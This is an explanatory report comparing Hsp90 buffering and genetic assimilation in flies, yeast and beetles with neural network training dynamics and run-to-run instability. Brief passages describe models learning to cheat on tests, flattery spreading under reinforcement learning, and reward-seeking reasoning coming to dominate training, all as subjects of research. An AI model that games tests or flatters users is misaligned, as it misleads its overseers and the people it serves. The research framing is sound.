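An abnormality that appears after Hsp90 is lost might come from a new mutation instead of an old, hidden one. Transposons are stretches of DNA that can move to new places in the genome, sometimes damaging a gene. Hsp90 supports a system that keeps them inactive in the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. *Hsp90 depletion goes wild* (Siegal and Masel, 2012) describes a 2010 study in which Specchia and colleagues found that reducing Hsp90 activity can disrupt this system, and traced one fly abnormality to a newly inserted transposon.

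Siegal and Masel think this probably doesn't explain the 1998 results, because transposons seem to become active only after a much larger loss of Hsp90 than the halving in those flies. Part of their evidence concerns Piwi, a protein that works with Hsp90 to silence transposons. Mothers with only one working copy of the piwi gene had more offspring with an abnormal eye outgrowth, but showed no increase in transposon activity. In yeast, too, Hsp90 has to fall further to change the number of chromosomes than to reveal cryptic variation.

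Hsp90 may also affect how cells package their DNA, and that packaging influences which genes are active. In *Evidence for an epigenetic mechanism by which Hsp90 acts as a capacitor*, Sollars, Lu and colleagues (2003) found that later generations of a genetically uniform strain of flies inherited an abnormal eye trait even after Hsp90 function returned. They attribute this to an inherited change in DNA packaging. If they are right, breeding from abnormal flies could spread a trait without any hidden differences in DNA sequence.

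Another difficulty is that Hsp90 sometimes enables mutations to have an effect. A component that does this is called a potentiator, and variation is greater when it is present. Tawfeeq, Konstantinidis and colleagues describe an example in *Gim3 buffers and potentiates de novo mutations that affect fluconazole susceptibility* (2026). Leah Cowen and Lindquist had earlier studied yeast that had evolved resistance to the antifungal drug fluconazole. Strains exposed to a high dose all at once carried mutations in the gene ERG3 and became sensitive again when Hsp90 fell. Strains that had adapted to slowly rising doses carried mutations in another gene and stayed resistant. Resistance therefore depended on Hsp90 only in the first group.

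### Ninety-four yeast lines

Most of these experiments used variants that had already survived natural selection. *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* (Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) examines how Hsp90 affects mutations that selection has barely touched. The study used 94 lines of baker's yeast descended from one strain. An earlier team had produced each line by picking one colony at random, letting it multiply and repeating this 100 times, over about 2,062 generations. Because the team picked colonies regardless of size, mutations that slowed growth had a better chance of surviving than they would in nature. The lines averaged about four single-letter mutations each, plus a larger number in repetitive DNA.

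Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues grew every line with and without a low dose of geldanamycin, which hardly affected growth. They photographed the cells under a microscope, typically 500 to 1,000 per line in each condition, and measured 132 features, such as the position of the nucleus and the angle of the bud. Many of these features vary together, so the team condensed them into 29 composite traits. The drug can change both the differences between lines and the differences among cells of the same line, and their statistical model separated the two.

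Inhibiting Hsp90 significantly reduced the variance between lines in 7 of the 29 traits and significantly increased it in none. If Hsp90 buffered new mutations, inhibiting it should have made the lines more different. To the extent that Hsp90 affected variance, it tended to increase the effects of these mutations. The tendency remained when the researchers looked only at 20 lines with a single mutation in the protein-coding part of the genome, so it didn't depend on mutations acting in combination.

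Geldanamycin might have acted through something other than Hsp90, such as slower growth. To check, the researchers also tried radicicol, an Hsp90 inhibitor with an unrelated chemical structure. Across the 29 traits, the median correlation between the lines' responses to the two drugs was 0.95, compared with 0.76 between their responses to geldanamycin and to a shortened growth period.

They then repeated the experiment with four collections of yeast that had lived under selection: 36 strains used to brew ale, 24 from varied habitats around the world, 18 of a wild relative from English soil, and 18 derived from those wild strains. Inhibiting Hsp90 tended to increase the variance in all four collections. The last two share ancestry, so the four collections are weaker evidence than four independent samples would be, but the result agrees with the earlier findings in flies.

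Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues also tested 78 offspring of a cross between two very different natural strains, to rule out the possibility that the original strain of the 94 lines was unusual. Selection had acted on the individual variants in these offspring, but not on their new combinations. Inhibiting Hsp90 tended to lower the variance in these offspring too.

In some Arabidopsis studies, the abnormalities seen in a line treated with Hsp90 inhibitors also occurred in untreated plants of that line, but less often and in milder form. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues suggest that Hsp90 may have been reducing differences among plants of the same line, rather than hiding genetic differences between lines.

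### Line spreading and line crossing

Removing Hsp90 can affect genotypes differently without changing how much they vary overall. Geneticists graph the effect by drawing a line between each genotype's values with and without Hsp90. They call the change line spreading if the genotypes move further apart or closer together, and line crossing if they change order, so that a genotype with a high value now has a low one.

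Only line spreading is evidence of buffering or potentiation. The 94 yeast lines clearly differed in their response to the drug for 27 of the 29 traits, but line crossing accounted for most of that difference in all 27. Hsp90 changed the effects of many of the mutations without consistently making them larger or smaller.

A small invented example shows how selection can turn line crossing into apparent buffering. Six genotypes have the following trait values.

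| Genotype | With Hsp90 | Without Hsp90 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | −4 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | −4 |
| F | 4 | 0 |

Both columns contain the same six numbers in a different order. The mean is 0 in each, and the variance is

(16 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 16) / 6 ≈ 5.7.

Removing Hsp90 therefore changes the rank of all six genotypes but leaves the variance the same, so Hsp90 is neither a buffer nor a potentiator here.

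Now suppose the population lives with Hsp90 and selection removes any genotype with a trait value outside −1 to 1. Genotypes A and F disappear, leaving B, C, D and E. With Hsp90, their values are −1, 0, 0 and 1, and the variance is 0.5. Without it, their values are 4, −1, 1 and −4, and the variance is 8.5.

Hsp90 affects each genotype exactly as it did before selection. But a biologist who studied only the survivors would see variance rise seventeenfold when Hsp90 was removed, and might conclude that Hsp90 is a powerful buffer. The variance rises because selection narrowed the range of traits expressed with Hsp90, the condition in which the population lived, and did not act on the traits expressed without it. Selection even removed genotypes A and F, which would have had average traits without Hsp90.

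The two kinds of change can also be separated algebraically. Let x be a genotype's trait with Hsp90 and y its trait without. If σ_x and σ_y are the standard deviations and r is the correlation between x and y, then

Var(y − x) = (σ_y − σ_x)² + 2σ_xσ_y(1 − r).

The left side measures how much the genotypes differ in their response to losing Hsp90. The squared term on the right is the part due to spreading, and the rest is due to crossing. For all six genotypes the total is 14, all of it from crossing. For the four survivors the total is 13, with about 4.9, or 38 percent, from spreading. Similarly, line crossing dominated in every yeast collection, but spreading had a larger share in the natural strains than in the 94 lines or the 78 offspring.

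Selection can even make a potentiator look like a buffer. If every value in the right-hand column of the table were halved, removing Hsp90 would lower the variance among all six genotypes from 5.7 to 1.4, but would still raise it among the four survivors, from 0.5 to 2.1. In the yeast experiments, variance likewise tended to fall in the unselected lines and rise in the natural strains.

Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues conclude that biologists should not describe Hsp90 as an agent of genetic canalization. Their evidence is strong for the shape of yeast cells under mild inhibition of Hsp90, but less direct for animals, where nobody has run an equally thorough test on unselected mutations. Still, it shows that even frequent observations of the release of cryptic variation do not establish that Hsp90 buffers mutations in general.

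### Small eyes in flour beetles

Hsp90 could still act as a capacitor without making organisms more robust to new mutations. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues accept that natural populations contain many variants whose effects Hsp90 hides and stress might release. A capacitor matters for evolution only if some of the released traits are useful, and until recently the evidence that some are useful came mostly from yeast.

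In *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025) looked for such a trait in red flour beetles descended from ones collected in Croatia in 2010. They injected male pupae with RNA that blocks the beetle's Hsp83 gene, then mated them as adults with untreated females. Among the grandchildren, 32 of 757 adults had unusually small eyes, a trait the researchers had never seen in this population. All 32 came from 2 of the 15 families, and more than a quarter of the beetles in those two families had the trait.

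They then fed larvae a drug that inhibits Hsp90. At the higher dose, 39 of 764 offspring had the same small eyes, and the trait reappeared in two repeats, though in fewer than 1 percent of the beetles. In adults, the small eyes had less than half the normal area and about a quarter of the normal number of facets. When they crossed small-eyed beetles from the RNA experiment with those from the drug experiment, all the offspring had small eyes. This suggests that both groups carried the same recessive variant, which takes effect only when a beetle inherits a copy from each parent. A new transposon is an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to land in the same place twice.

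Small eyes were an advantage under constant light, where small-eyed pairs averaged 24.3 offspring and normal-eyed pairs from the same families averaged 18.3. Under an ordinary cycle of light and dark, the averages were 21.0 and 20.4, and the difference was not significant.

Sayed and colleagues compared the DNA of small-eyed and normal-eyed beetles and traced the trait to a region containing atonal, a gene insects need to form light-sensing cells. Blocking atonal in normal larvae produced the same small eyes in 41 to 74 percent of adults, depending on the experiment. Cutting Hsp83 activity by about half also reduced atonal activity by about 70 percent. The researchers found no change in the atonal protein that could explain the trait, and suspect a variant in the nearby DNA that controls when and where the gene is active.

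The study links a trait released by Hsp90 inhibition to a gene and to a benefit in an animal, which earlier work had not done. It is less clear how much Hsp90 had been hiding the variant. In the lines bred for small eyes, almost every beetle had the trait even though Hsp83 was as active as usual. A rare recessive variant can also stay hidden because few beetles inherit two copies. Families in which about a quarter of the offspring have small eyes fit this explanation, since that is the expected share when each parent carries one copy. Sayed and colleagues think DNA packaging also plays a part, since drugs that affect it caused some small-eyed beetles to have normal-eyed offspring.

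The variant probably came from the natural population, so the beetle results can't show whether Hsp90 buffers most new mutations. They support the narrower claim that lowering Hsp90 can expose a trait that selection might then favor.

### How to test a proposed buffer

Testing whether a component is a buffer requires variants that selection has not filtered while the component was present. The researcher measures the same trait in every variant with and without the component, then compares the variance between variants and their rank order across the two conditions. The component is a buffer against that kind of variation if removing it raises the variance, and a potentiator if removing it lowers the variance. If only the rank order changes, the component interacts with the variants but is neither. The same test can apply to a component of neural network training, provided that nobody tuned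 the other settings with that component in place.

Richardson and colleagues (2013) had already run such a test on H2A.Z, a yeast protein that helps package DNA, in *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness to, New Mutations*. Earlier work had shown that H2A.Z makes the shape of yeast cells less sensitive to disturbances inside and outside the cell. But in lines that had accumulated mutations under minimal selection, it did not make cell shape more robust to those mutations.

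Some genes do appear to buffer new mutations. In *Genes involved in protein folding and chromatin organization buffer genetic variation*, Frickel and colleagues (2024) deleted yeast genes one at a time, added random mutations and measured the growth of 1.8 million mutated strains. Deleting any of a small set of genes increased the effects of new mutations. One was GIM3, which helps fold the proteins of the cell's internal skeleton.

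Yet GIM3 can also be a potentiator. Tawfeeq and colleagues randomly mutated yeast, then grew some of the cells with GIM3 and some without it. On a high dose of fluconazole, the cells with the gene produced about four times as many resistant colonies. Without added mutations, losing the gene did not make yeast more sensitive to the drug, so GIM3 seems to have helped the mutations produce resistance. More than 80 percent of the resistant mutants needed GIM3 to grow well on the drug, but this figure is harder to interpret because the researchers had selected those mutants for growing on the drug with GIM3 present. The colony counts avoid this problem, since both groups faced the drug only after they had gained or lost the gene.

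Even with a sound test, researchers have to decide how many mutations a gene must affect before they call it a buffer. Kevin Verstrepen, who led the work on GIM3, told Ball that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because many genes, perhaps most, interact with others.

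## Genetic assimilation and its possible counterparts in training

The fly lines that Rutherford and Lindquist bred for deformities kept producing them after Hsp90 worked normally again. Waddington had found the same pattern decades earlier, using heat and ether instead of an Hsp90 mutation, and named it genetic assimilation. An environmental stimulus first produces a trait, selection favors the individuals that respond, and eventually the trait appears without the stimulus.

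### Heat, ether and selection

Two short crossveins connect the long veins of a fruit fly's wing. Waddington heated pupae of a wild Edinburgh strain to 40°C for four hours. Some of the adults had a gap in the posterior crossvein or lacked it, and he called them crossveinless. Unheated flies of the strain never showed the trait.

He then started two lines and heated the pupae of both in every generation. In the upward line he bred only from crossveinless flies, and in the downward line only from flies that still had normal wings. He also checked some unheated flies from each generation of the upward line. The table shows the share of crossveinless flies.

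| Generation | Upward line, heated | Downward line, heated | Upward line, unheated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 34% | – | 0 |
| 5 | 62% | 34% | 0 |
| 14 | 79% | 8% | a few flies |
| 16 | 85% | 7% | 1–2% |
| 20 | 98% | 23% | – |

Part of the jump at generation 5 occurred because Waddington began heating pupae only when they were 21 to 23 hours old, the age at which they were most sensitive. He had no good explanation for the later rebound in the downward line.

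Waddington bred four "high" lines from the unheated crossveinless flies of generation 16. Without any heat shock, 67 to 95 percent of the flies in these lines were crossveinless at 25°C, and 99 to 100 percent were at 18°C. The trait was therefore more common at the cooler temperature, even though it had begun as a response to heat. Waddington pointed out that a brief heat shock need not have the same effect as a change within the normal temperature range.

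In the other experiment, he exposed embryos to ether vapor. In some of them the halteres, the small balancing organs behind the wings, grew into something like a second pair of wings, a form called bithorax. *Inheritance of Acquired Traits in Insects and Other Animals* (Gowri and Monteiro, 2021) reports that after fewer than 30 generations of selection, some flies developed the bithorax form without ether treatment. When other researchers repeated the experiment in 1996, eight generations of selection raised the response to ether from 13 percent to a plateau of 45 percent. Selection had favored particular variants of Ubx, a gene that controls how this part of the body develops.

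Waddington denied that he was defending the inheritance of acquired characters, the idea that parents pass on changes their surroundings made in them, though some of his contemporaries read him that way. The lines had responded to selection from the start, so the strain must already have contained useful variants. Crosses also showed that many genes contributed to the trait. For new mutations to spread so quickly, they would have had to appear in all of those genes and in many flies at once.

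### The threshold model

Geneticists explain these results with liability, the sum of everything in a fly that pushes it toward the trait. Suppose liability follows a normal distribution, and a fly is crossveinless only if its liability is at least 3 standard deviations above the original mean. Then 0.13 percent of flies show the trait. A heat shock that adds 2 standard deviations to every fly's liability raises this to 16 percent. If selection raises the mean by the same amount, 16 percent of flies show the trait without heat, and 84 percent with it.

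In this model, heat causes no heritable change. It only reveals which flies already have a high liability, a difference that is normally hidden (cryptic variation). *Evolution of genetic assimilation* describes an equivalent version in which heat lowers the threshold instead of raising the liability. A mutation can also serve as the stimulus. In *Selective breeding modifies mef2ca mutant incomplete penetrance*, researchers bred zebrafish for abnormalities that normally require two mutant copies of a gene, until the abnormalities began to appear in fish with one copy.

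The model roughly fits Waddington's figures. In generation 16, 85 percent of heated flies and about 1.5 percent of unheated ones were crossveinless, which implies that the heat shock produced a shift of about 3.2 standard deviations. With that value, the model predicts that about 1 in 500 unheated flies would be crossveinless in generation 5, few enough to miss, and about 1 in 110 in generation 11. Waddington found none until generation 14, which is later than the model predicts unless his unheated samples were small.

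Waddington believed that selection also stabilized the new form of development, so that the crossveinless wing became canalized in its turn. The threshold model doesn't need this step, and his data give it limited support. For a trait that is either present or absent, the variance is

p · (1 − p),

where p is the share of individuals with the trait. The variance is about 0.001 when p is 0.13 percent and about 0.13 when p is 16 percent, and it peaks at 50 percent. Assimilation therefore makes a trait more variable at first, and the trait becomes uniform only if selection carries it close to 100 percent. The high lines had reached that point at 18°C. At 25°C, as many as a third of the flies in a line still had normal wings.

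### Old variants or new ones?

The threshold model assumes that the variants existed before the experiment began. In *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by sequencing flies before and after selection. They studied extra wing veins, another effect of heating pupae, in four inbred lines and in a mixed population bred from all four. In some groups they heated the pupae and bred from the flies with extra veins. In others they selected for extra veins without heat, and a control group had neither heat nor selection.

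In the mixed population, extra veins persisted in unheated offspring from the eighth generation onward. Further selection without heat spread the trait to every fly. But the groups that had never experienced heat evolved extra veins too, so heat was not essential. Under the threshold model, a few flies were probably already above the threshold in normal conditions.

Of the four inbred lines, one assimilated the trait, one never did, and two died out after three generations of heat shocks. The line that assimilated the trait had 3.9 times as much genetic variation as the line that never did. Inbreeding usually removes such variation, but some chromosomes in this line carried a long inverted segment, which probably preserved the variation by hindering the exchange of DNA between paired chromosomes.

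One of the selected variants, a transposon in the gene Cad96Ca, was already present in the starting populations and became more common in every selected group, with or without heat. Cad96Ca was also less active in these groups, and reducing its activity in other flies produced extra veins. In the inbred line that assimilated the trait, the Hsp90 gene had become less active as well, and losing one working copy of it also produced extra veins. The mixed population had changed in many more genes, and some of the changes occurred only with heat or only without it.

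In 2017 Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues repeated Waddington's procedure and found that new mutations can also drive assimilation, according to Genes to Genomes, the blog of the Genetics Society of America. Heat can make transposons move, and selection might then spread the new insertions. If that had happened in the extra-vein experiment, the assimilated flies should have shared new insertions at high frequency. Sabarís and colleagues found no new insertion that was present in more than half of the chromosomes they sampled from any assimilated group. Eight insertions had a frequency above 10 percent, but none lay in a protein-coding region or was associated with a gene whose activity had changed.

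Inherited changes in DNA packaging are harder to exclude. The unheated groups evolved the same trait and the least variable line never assimilated it, which suggests that heat-induced changes were not the main cause. But Sabarís and colleagues concede that they could not separate genetic inheritance from inheritance through DNA packaging in the more variable population, and they ran the selection experiment on the successful inbred line only once. Their result is strong evidence that existing variants are enough for assimilation, but new mutations may still have mattered in the 2017 flies.

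### A prompt in place of heat

A prompt can bring out a behavior that a language model otherwise rarely shows, much as heat brought out missing veins. Context distillation, also called prompt distillation, makes such a behavior appear without the prompt. The trainer records how the model answers with an instruction in front of each question, for example to reply politely, and then trains it to give the same answers without the instruction. If c is the instruction and x the question, training brings

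p_new(answer | x) close to p_old(answer | c, x).

The comparisons with genetic assimilation and, below, with inoculation prompting are original to this report. Context distillation resembles assimilation in its outcome but not its mechanism, because it copies the prompted behavior without selecting among answers. If the prompted model is polite in 16 percent of its answers, a perfect copy is polite in 16 percent too, whereas Waddington's selection kept raising the share of heated flies that were crossveinless until it reached nearly all of them. Context distillation is closer to the inheritance of acquired characters, because the prompt's effect passes directly into the model's weights. Selection occurs only if the trainer filters the answers, for instance by training only on the polite ones.

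Inoculation prompting uses a prompt to try to keep a model from acquiring an unwanted trait. Suppose a set of training examples teaches a useful skill along with such a trait, as when programs solve a task but cheat on its tests. During training, the trainer adds an instruction that asks for the cheating. The aim is for the finished model, used without the instruction, to cheat less than if it had been trained on the same examples without the instruction.

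This looks like assimilation in reverse, since Waddington's flies were also exposed to the stimulus throughout selection but ended up showing more of the trait without it. However, the baselines differ: Waddington compared his flies with the strain before selection, while the trainer compares the model with one trained without the prompt.

The threshold model can produce both results at once. Take the earlier example, breed only from flies that show the trait, and assume that half of the parents' extra liability passes to their offspring while the spread stays the same. After one generation:

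| Selection | Parents' mean liability | Offspring's mean liability | Unheated offspring with the trait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With heat | 1.53 | 0.76 | 1.3% |
| Without heat | 3.28 | 1.64 | 8.7% |

Both procedures raise the trait's frequency above its original 0.13 percent, and when selection is done with heat, this rise is assimilation. Selection with heat raises the frequency less, because heat supplied part of what the parents needed to cross the threshold. But heat gives the breeder far more parents to choose from, 16 in 100 instead of 1 in 740.

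A prompt may weaken learning for a similar reason. When a model trains on an example of a yes-or-no behavior that it already gives probability p, training raises the log-odds of that behavior in proportion to 1 − p. A prompt that raises the probability from 1 percent to 90 percent therefore reduces this factor from 0.99 to 0.1. A network can also learn the behavior as a response to that particular prompt. The threshold model of the flies has no equivalent, because each variant adds the same liability with and without heat.

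### Selection among sampled answers

Assimilation needs variants to select among. Plain gradient descent on fixed text has none, since the text sets the target and the network moves toward it. Reinforcement learning supplies them. In a common form, the model writes several answers to each question, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

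Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to track the average of a trait from one generation to the next. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, T its average over all answers, and ω the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. If each answer keeps the same trait value, then

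change in T = Cov(ω, s).

For example, suppose 20 percent of answers flatter the user, and one training step makes each of those 1.2 times as likely and every other answer 0.95 times as likely. The share of flattering answers then rises to 24 percent, and the covariance is 0.04. This can happen even if the reward does not explicitly favor flattery, as long as flattering answers tend to score well for some other reason. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and compare it to the Soviet fox-breeding experiment, in which selection for tameness also produced floppy ears.

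The equation was tested on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Prompts included another person's suggested answer as a hint, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Training lasted 100 steps, with three seeds for each level of hint accuracy. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint on a separate set of 512 questions. When the training hints were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or were absent, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end of training. The equation's estimate of the final change was within 0.033 of the measured change.

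The equation is a form of accounting, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't predict where training will go. It would also hold for training on fixed text, so a good fit alone can't show that selection among the model's own answers caused a change. The hint experiment is better evidence, because changing how often the hint agreed with the reward changed the behavior.

Soubki and colleagues note that in a simulation with a fixed list of possible answers, a trait can't spread if no answer displays it. A prompt could act most like Waddington's heat shock here, by making a rare behavior appear more often. If a behavior appears in 0.13 percent of answers, a group of eight answers has about a 1 percent chance of including it. If a prompt raises the rate to 16 percent, the chance is about 75 percent, and the reward can then favor the behavior. Whether the behavior later appears without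 the prompt depends on how the network generalizes. Training on fixed text can avoid the rarity problem because the text can include examples that the model would almost never write.

A rare behavior may also spread without a special prompt if it is rewarded in many settings. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model of reward-seeking, in which a network reasons about how to earn reward instead of just doing what happens to earn it. Such reasoning can start out rarer and still dominate by the end of training if the training is diverse enough. So far this is a hypothesis drawn from a mathematical model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

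In all these cases, the population is a set of answers from one network rather than a set of networks. A crossveinless fly passes its own genes to its offspring, but the answers all come from the same weights, so rewarding one can change the probability of many others. Selecting among whole training runs would more closely resemble breeding flies, but trainers usually do that only when they compare finished models and keep the best.

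The design that Sabarís and colleagues used could still apply to reinforcement learning. A researcher could reward a behavior in two groups of runs, using a prompt that elicits it in only one of them, and give a control group neither the reward nor the prompt. The researcher would then test every model without the prompt. Training several seeds in each group would also show whether the behavior had become canalized, because its average rate could rise even if the rate still varied widely from run to run.

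## How small perturbations separate training runs

A researcher can test whether training enlarges or shrinks small differences by starting two runs almost identically, giving both the same random choices from then on, and measuring how far apart they finish. Training several networks with different seeds shows how much the results vary, but it can't answer this question because the runs start from unrelated weights and see their examples in different orders.

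### Training as a repeated map

Let θ(t) stand for all the weights of a network after t steps, and ξ(t) for the random choices at that step, such as which examples go into the batch. One training step is a function F that turns the current weights into the next ones:

θ(t + 1) = F(θ(t), ξ(t)).

A training run applies the update F thousands of times. If every random choice is fixed, the final weights depend only on the starting weights, much as a gene network in Andreas Wagner's model always develops the same pattern from the same starting state.

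Suppose two copies of a network differ by a small amount d in one direction, and let h be the curvature of the loss in that direction, meaning how fast its slope changes. After one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the difference is

(1 − ηh) · d.

This has the same form as the feedback that corrects deviations in an embryo, with ηh in place of the fraction k. If η = 0.1 and h = 5, each step halves the difference. If h = −1, the loss curves downward, as at the top of a hill, and the difference grows by 10 percent per step, becoming nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. If h = 25, each step overshoots, and the difference changes sign and grows by half. The copies therefore separate wherever the curvature is negative or greater than 2/η.

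In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed a model's initial weights by the smallest amount the computer could represent. With a single-layer classifier, whose loss is convex, the whole run stayed close to the original, but in networks with more layers the same change led to very different final weights.

### The spawn-and-perturb experiment

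Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured this separation at different points in training. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network for t steps.
2. Copy it and slightly change the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same random alterations to the images and deterministic arithmetic.
4. Compare the two finished networks.

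Without the change in step 2, the copies finish training identical, so any final difference comes from that perturbation and how training affects it.

The main experiments used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained for 25,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tested two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation moves the weights along the gradient of a randomly chosen batch, like one extra training step. A Gaussian perturbation adds random numbers drawn from the distribution that supplied the initial weights. The size of both is measured relative to the initial weights, so a perturbation of 0.01 is about 1 percent as large as those weights.

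Earlier studies used the same basic method. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, and Fort and colleagues (2020) copied partly trained networks and then trained each copy with a different data order. The copies therefore received a new disturbance at every step, as ordinary runs do. A single perturbation is a milder test, but it lets researchers choose the size of the disturbance and see how much training amplifies it.

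### Loss barriers

The distance between two sets of weights is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because some changes to the weights greatly affect the output and others don't affect it at all. Kwok and colleagues relied mainly on the loss barrier. Let θ and θ′ be the final weights of the two copies and L the loss. Averaging the two networks weight by weight, in proportions α and 1 − α, gives a network on the straight line between them. The barrier is

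B = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) ].

The last two terms subtract the loss expected if it changed evenly from one endpoint to the other. Suppose the two networks have losses of 0.10 and 0.20, and the network midway between them has a loss of 1.35. The expected loss at the midpoint is 0.15, so the rise there is 1.20. If the rise is no greater anywhere else on the line, B = 1.20.

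Two networks with a barrier near zero are linearly mode connected, and Kwok and colleagues treat them as being in the same basin. Networks with a barrier between them can still be joined by a curved path of low loss. Earlier researchers found such paths between image classifiers that started from different weights, so basins are less isolated than the valleys in Waddington's picture.

Frankle and colleagues measured barriers in classification error, counting a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier. When they copied a network at the start of training, averaging the trained copies usually produced a network no better than random guessing. Only the copies of a small classifier of handwritten digits finished in one basin. Copies of ResNet-20 shared a basin if they separated after 3 percent of training. Copies of ResNet-50, a larger network trained on the much bigger ImageNet collection,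 did so if they separated after 20 percent.

Copies made later have fewer steps in which to drift apart, and that alone could produce this result. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the later copies for the full number of steps and restarted the learning rate schedule. For the two CIFAR-10 networks they tested, the barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment. Early training had therefore made the networks harder to divert.

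### The early unstable phase

Kwok and colleagues found that batch perturbations of 0.01 percent produced large barriers when applied at the start of training. So did changing a single weight by much less than the rounding differences that hardware produces. The same perturbations produced much lower barriers when applied after 0.5 percent of training (125 steps), while the learning rate was still rising toward the peak it reached at 2 percent. In the second half of training, only perturbations of about 10 percent produced any barrier.

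At the start of training, Gaussian and batch perturbations both produced high barriers, so the direction of the perturbation mattered little. Later, networks tolerated Gaussian perturbations better than batch perturbations of the same size. Anyone who claims that a network has become stable therefore has to say which kind of perturbation it is stable to.

The one-step formula holds for only a short time in these runs, because the curvature changes as the weights move. Neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over the course of training, though the distance would have if the curvature had stayed constant. Copies that began with perturbations of different sizes separated along nearly the same curve.

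Lin and Wang found a similar pattern with their weight-decay pulses in grokking networks.

### Reordering the neurons

A barrier can also separate two networks that compute the same function. For example, suppose a network has two neurons, each of which multiplies the input x by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. It outputs |x|, the absolute value of x, whether the weights are 1 and −1 or −1 and 1. But averaging the weights of these two networks gives a network with both weights at zero, which outputs 0 for every input. If the right answer is |x| and the inputs are 1 and −1, the mean squared error is 0 at both ends of the line between the two networks and 1 in the middle, so the barrier is 1.

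Swapping the two neurons in one of the networks removes this barrier. Such a reordering is called a permutation, and a layer of n neurons has n! of them. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that networks trained from different initial weights would be linearly connected after the right permutation. *BUMP* (2026) reports that researchers confirmed the conjecture in 2023 with a neuron-matching method called Git Re-Basin, but only for very wide networks with a particular kind of normalization. It also reports that others extended the result to more ordinary networks, and that in 2025 Theus and colleagues connected transformers, the architecture of most language models, by allowing for other symmetries besides permutations.

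Kwok and colleagues applied neuron matching to their perturbed and unperturbed copies, and the barriers did not fall. They conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions, rather than the same function with its neurons in a different order. The result supports this conclusion because matching usually lowers the barrier at least somewhat between networks with different initial weights. However, the method only approximates the best permutation, and a better one might still reduce the barrier. In the larger transformers they tested, the method found no reordering at all.

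### Which training settings help

When Kwok and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with other settings, extending warm-up, the period in which the learning rate climbs to its peak, from 2 to 20 percent of training lowered the barriers. A longer warm-up keeps the learning rate low while the network is most sensitive, which may explain the result. In the one-step formula with h = −1, a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies a difference by nearly 14,000 in 100 steps, while a rate of 0.01 multiplies it by only 2.7.

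Making the network wider and shallower, with about the same number of weights, improved stability more than any other single change. Combining this with the longer warm-up helped more than either change alone, but perturbations at the very start of training still produced barriers.

Barriers were higher with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients. The Adam runs also used a different learning rate and fewer steps, so the optimizer may not account for all of the increase. In the terms used for Hsp90, a longer warm-up acts as a buffer for the choice of basin, and Adam may act as a potentiator.

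Kwok and colleagues report in their main text that larger batches made training more stable and weight decay made it less stable, but in an appendix they report the opposite for both. An earlier study by Altıntaş and colleagues (2023) found that larger batches make networks more stable against ordinary training noise, which supports the main text on batch size, but the effect of weight decay remains unclear.

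All these tests perturbed the weights, so a setting that helps against such perturbations won't necessarily help training tolerate a different learning rate or network size.

### Runs that separate with every seed fixed

In ordinary training, the hardware itself introduces perturbations, because rounding depends on the order in which parallel processors add numbers. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. As a result, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

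*Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists two further causes, neither of which a seed controls. Some software tries several algorithms for an operation and keeps the fastest, which may differ from run to run. Some operations also let many processing units add to the same memory location in whatever order they finish.

Trainers can often switch to deterministic operations, but doing so slowed the operations by about 15 percent in Summers and Dinneen's test of one widely used software library. They also trained 100 small image classifiers for each of several sources of randomness, varying only that source. When they varied only the library's nondeterminism, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.23 when they varied only the initial weights. Pairs of models disagreed on about 10.5 percent of test images in the first case and 10.7 percent in the second. Training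 amplifies a small change in the weights to about the same extent whichever source caused it.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) observed the same process in language models with a billion weights. They started three runs with the same weights, seed, code and settings. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights already differed between runs, by a few parts in a million overall. After 100 steps, the difference was about 2 percent. It was almost the same whether two runs shared a machine or used separate machines with the same type of processor.

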